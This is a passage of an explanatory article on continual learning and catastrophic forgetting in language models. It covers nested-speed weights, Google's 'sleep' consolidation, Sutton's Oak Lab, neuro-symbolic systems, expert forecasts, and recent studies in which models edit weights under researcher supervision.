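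This should reduce forgetting in two ways. Rare updates give new training fewer chances to overwrite what the model has learned, and the stored experiences provide old examples to mix with the new ones, as in the alternating training on London and Paris.

Long-term memory can be stored as separate entries, such as notes, or in a small neural network. Separate entries are quick to add and easy to delete, but they keep accumulating and generalise poorly. A small network takes less space and generalises better, but its memories interfere with one another. Google's Titans design, for example, keeps the core model frozen and trains a small memory network whenever something surprising happens. Dorovatas and colleagues object that such designs only move catastrophic forgetting to another part of the system.

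Their position paper reports no experiments and leaves open how the system should decide what to add to the core model, which may be the hardest part. Huang and Ma found harmful claims in the memories of all four systems they studied, and training on such memories without checking them would build those claims into the model.

### Weights that change at different speeds

Google's Nested Learning changes the structure of the model itself. In an ordinary language model, the part that relates words in the context to one another responds to every new token, while the layers that hold most of its knowledge never change after training. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues treat these as two extremes and add parts that update at rates in between.

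They arrange blocks of weights in a chain and give each block its own update schedule. If the slowest block changes once every *C*ₘₐₓ steps, and another block changes *f* times as often, then that block waits

*C* = *C*ₘₐₓ/*f*

steps between updates. With *C*ₘₐₓ = 1,000 and *f* = 10, it collects corrections for 100 steps and then applies them together. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, and slow blocks keep it for longer. Hope, the model built on this idea, also has a small module that adjusts how it learns as it reads.

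The hotel example roughly shows why speed matters, although it uses smaller changes instead of rarer ones. If the "hotel" weight changes only a fifth as fast as the city weights, learning the Paris limit raises "hotel" by 10 and "Paris" by 50. The London prediction becomes £190 instead of £210. The model still forgets, though less, and learning more cities could push the prediction further off.

Behrouz and colleagues report that Hope was the most accurate of the methods they compared on three tests in which a model sorts texts into a growing list of categories. But in a later paper, *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) concede that Hope's design only postpones forgetting, because new knowledge still has to fit into the same number of weights.

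They therefore add a "sleep" phase with two stages. In the first, the system activates unused weights in a slower block and trains the enlarged network to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned. This resembles adding a new "Paris" weight while leaving "hotel" alone. In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about the new material. The system trains copies of the model on selected texts and rewards the model for texts that improve a copy's score.

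One experiment trained models on short passages, then tested whether they could answer questions about the passages without seeing them again. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model writes its own training material.

| Method | Trained on one passage | Trained on 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passages only | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
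| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep, two memory speeds | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory speeds | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the practice texts. Going from two memory speeds to four added only 0.8 points with one passage and 1.9 points with 200. Training on the passages alone taught the model almost nothing, which supports the doubt about data efficiency. The 200 passages were part of a single training run, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would keep old facts while learning new ones week after week.

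A translation test is more relevant to forgetting. The model had to learn two languages absent from its pre-training data, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model that relied on in-context learning lost most of its progress when it learned both. Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary further training caused catastrophic forgetting of at least one language.

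Sleep also did well on ARC puzzles. A model with about a billion weights solved 80% after training with sleep, compared with 72.5% for SEAL and none with in-context learning alone. But the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had left out ones that were unsolvable with standard settings. The result suggests that training can make up for a small model's weak in-context learning, a benefit that matters less for a model like Astra. Google's own researchers ran all its experiments and used only small models.

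### A new kind of learner

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), wants AI agents to learn continuously from their own experience instead of from human text. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from October 2026, he and his former student Javed describe their new company, Oak Lab, which aims to build such agents. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it will always need correcting, so a model with frozen weights is bound to go out of date.

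Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly replaces a few little-used units in a network with new ones. But the algorithm's best-known results, from 2024, concern a different problem, in which networks that train for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn. A network could keep that ability and still forget what it learned earlier.

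Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", while Google's sleep method depends on it. Google's results are evidence against rejecting it entirely, at least for learning facts from text. They are less informative about learning from actions, which is Oak Lab's concern. The lab aims to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, but has not yet done so.

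Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik also called for a new learning system in March 2026, one that would combine learning by observation with learning by action and switch between the two as needed. Such proposals have less evidence behind them than the other remedies, but they address more of the five capacities, since an agent that learned well from watching and acting might need less data and learn more from colleagues.

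### Facts and rules outside the network

An older proposal combines neural networks with explicit symbols, such as tables of facts and written rules. Adding a row for Paris to a table of hotel limits can't change the row for London. If the system uses a rule to reject an expense claim above the limit in that table, the rule is the real reason for the rejection, and anyone can read it. This approach could improve both memory and explainability, which weight updates are unlikely to do.

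Dorovatas and colleagues mention an early example, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which ran continuously for years, collecting knowledge from the web and combining several learning methods with rules. The difficulty is turning untidy questions, such as whether a dinner was a reasonable business expense, into symbols.

The game-playing model by Colas and colleagues is good evidence for combining neural networks with symbolic software. In it, a language model proposed rules and conventional software tested them, and the language model did far worse alone. Astra has since written its own programs to predict a game, so researchers no longer have to build all the symbolic parts by hand. An agent that uses a database and runs code already combines a network with symbols.

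### Who expects what

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" and that he did not expect a solution within a few years. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast several months later.

Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. They may have seen unpublished results, but they also have a commercial interest in the answer.

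Others think the question matters less than it seems. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger versions of existing systems to become indistinguishable from human learners in this respect, without a special method. Epoch's October results give his view some support, because more capable models took better notes and improved more with practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

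Research from the autumn of 2026 is mixed on whether models' weights stay frozen after release. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from 27 October, still describes language models as "largely static" after release. In November, two groups reported that models could edit weights directly (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had GPT-6 Astra change 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large improvement from such a small change suggests that the small model already had much of the ability and that the edit made it usable.

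In the other study, a model with 27 billion weights edited itself. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But it withdrew its edit in five of eight reported sessions, and three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The Rio Times found no independent replication, and the researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

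Douglas gave no test for what would count as a satisfying solution. The prediction had partly come true by October if an agent that improves over ten games by taking notes is enough. A stricter standard would require a model whose weights absorb months of experience in one job without losing older skills, and none of these results shows one. Cursor's frequent updates may come closest among products in use, but they improve a model that all its customers share, so they don't show that an agent can learn the habits of a single office.
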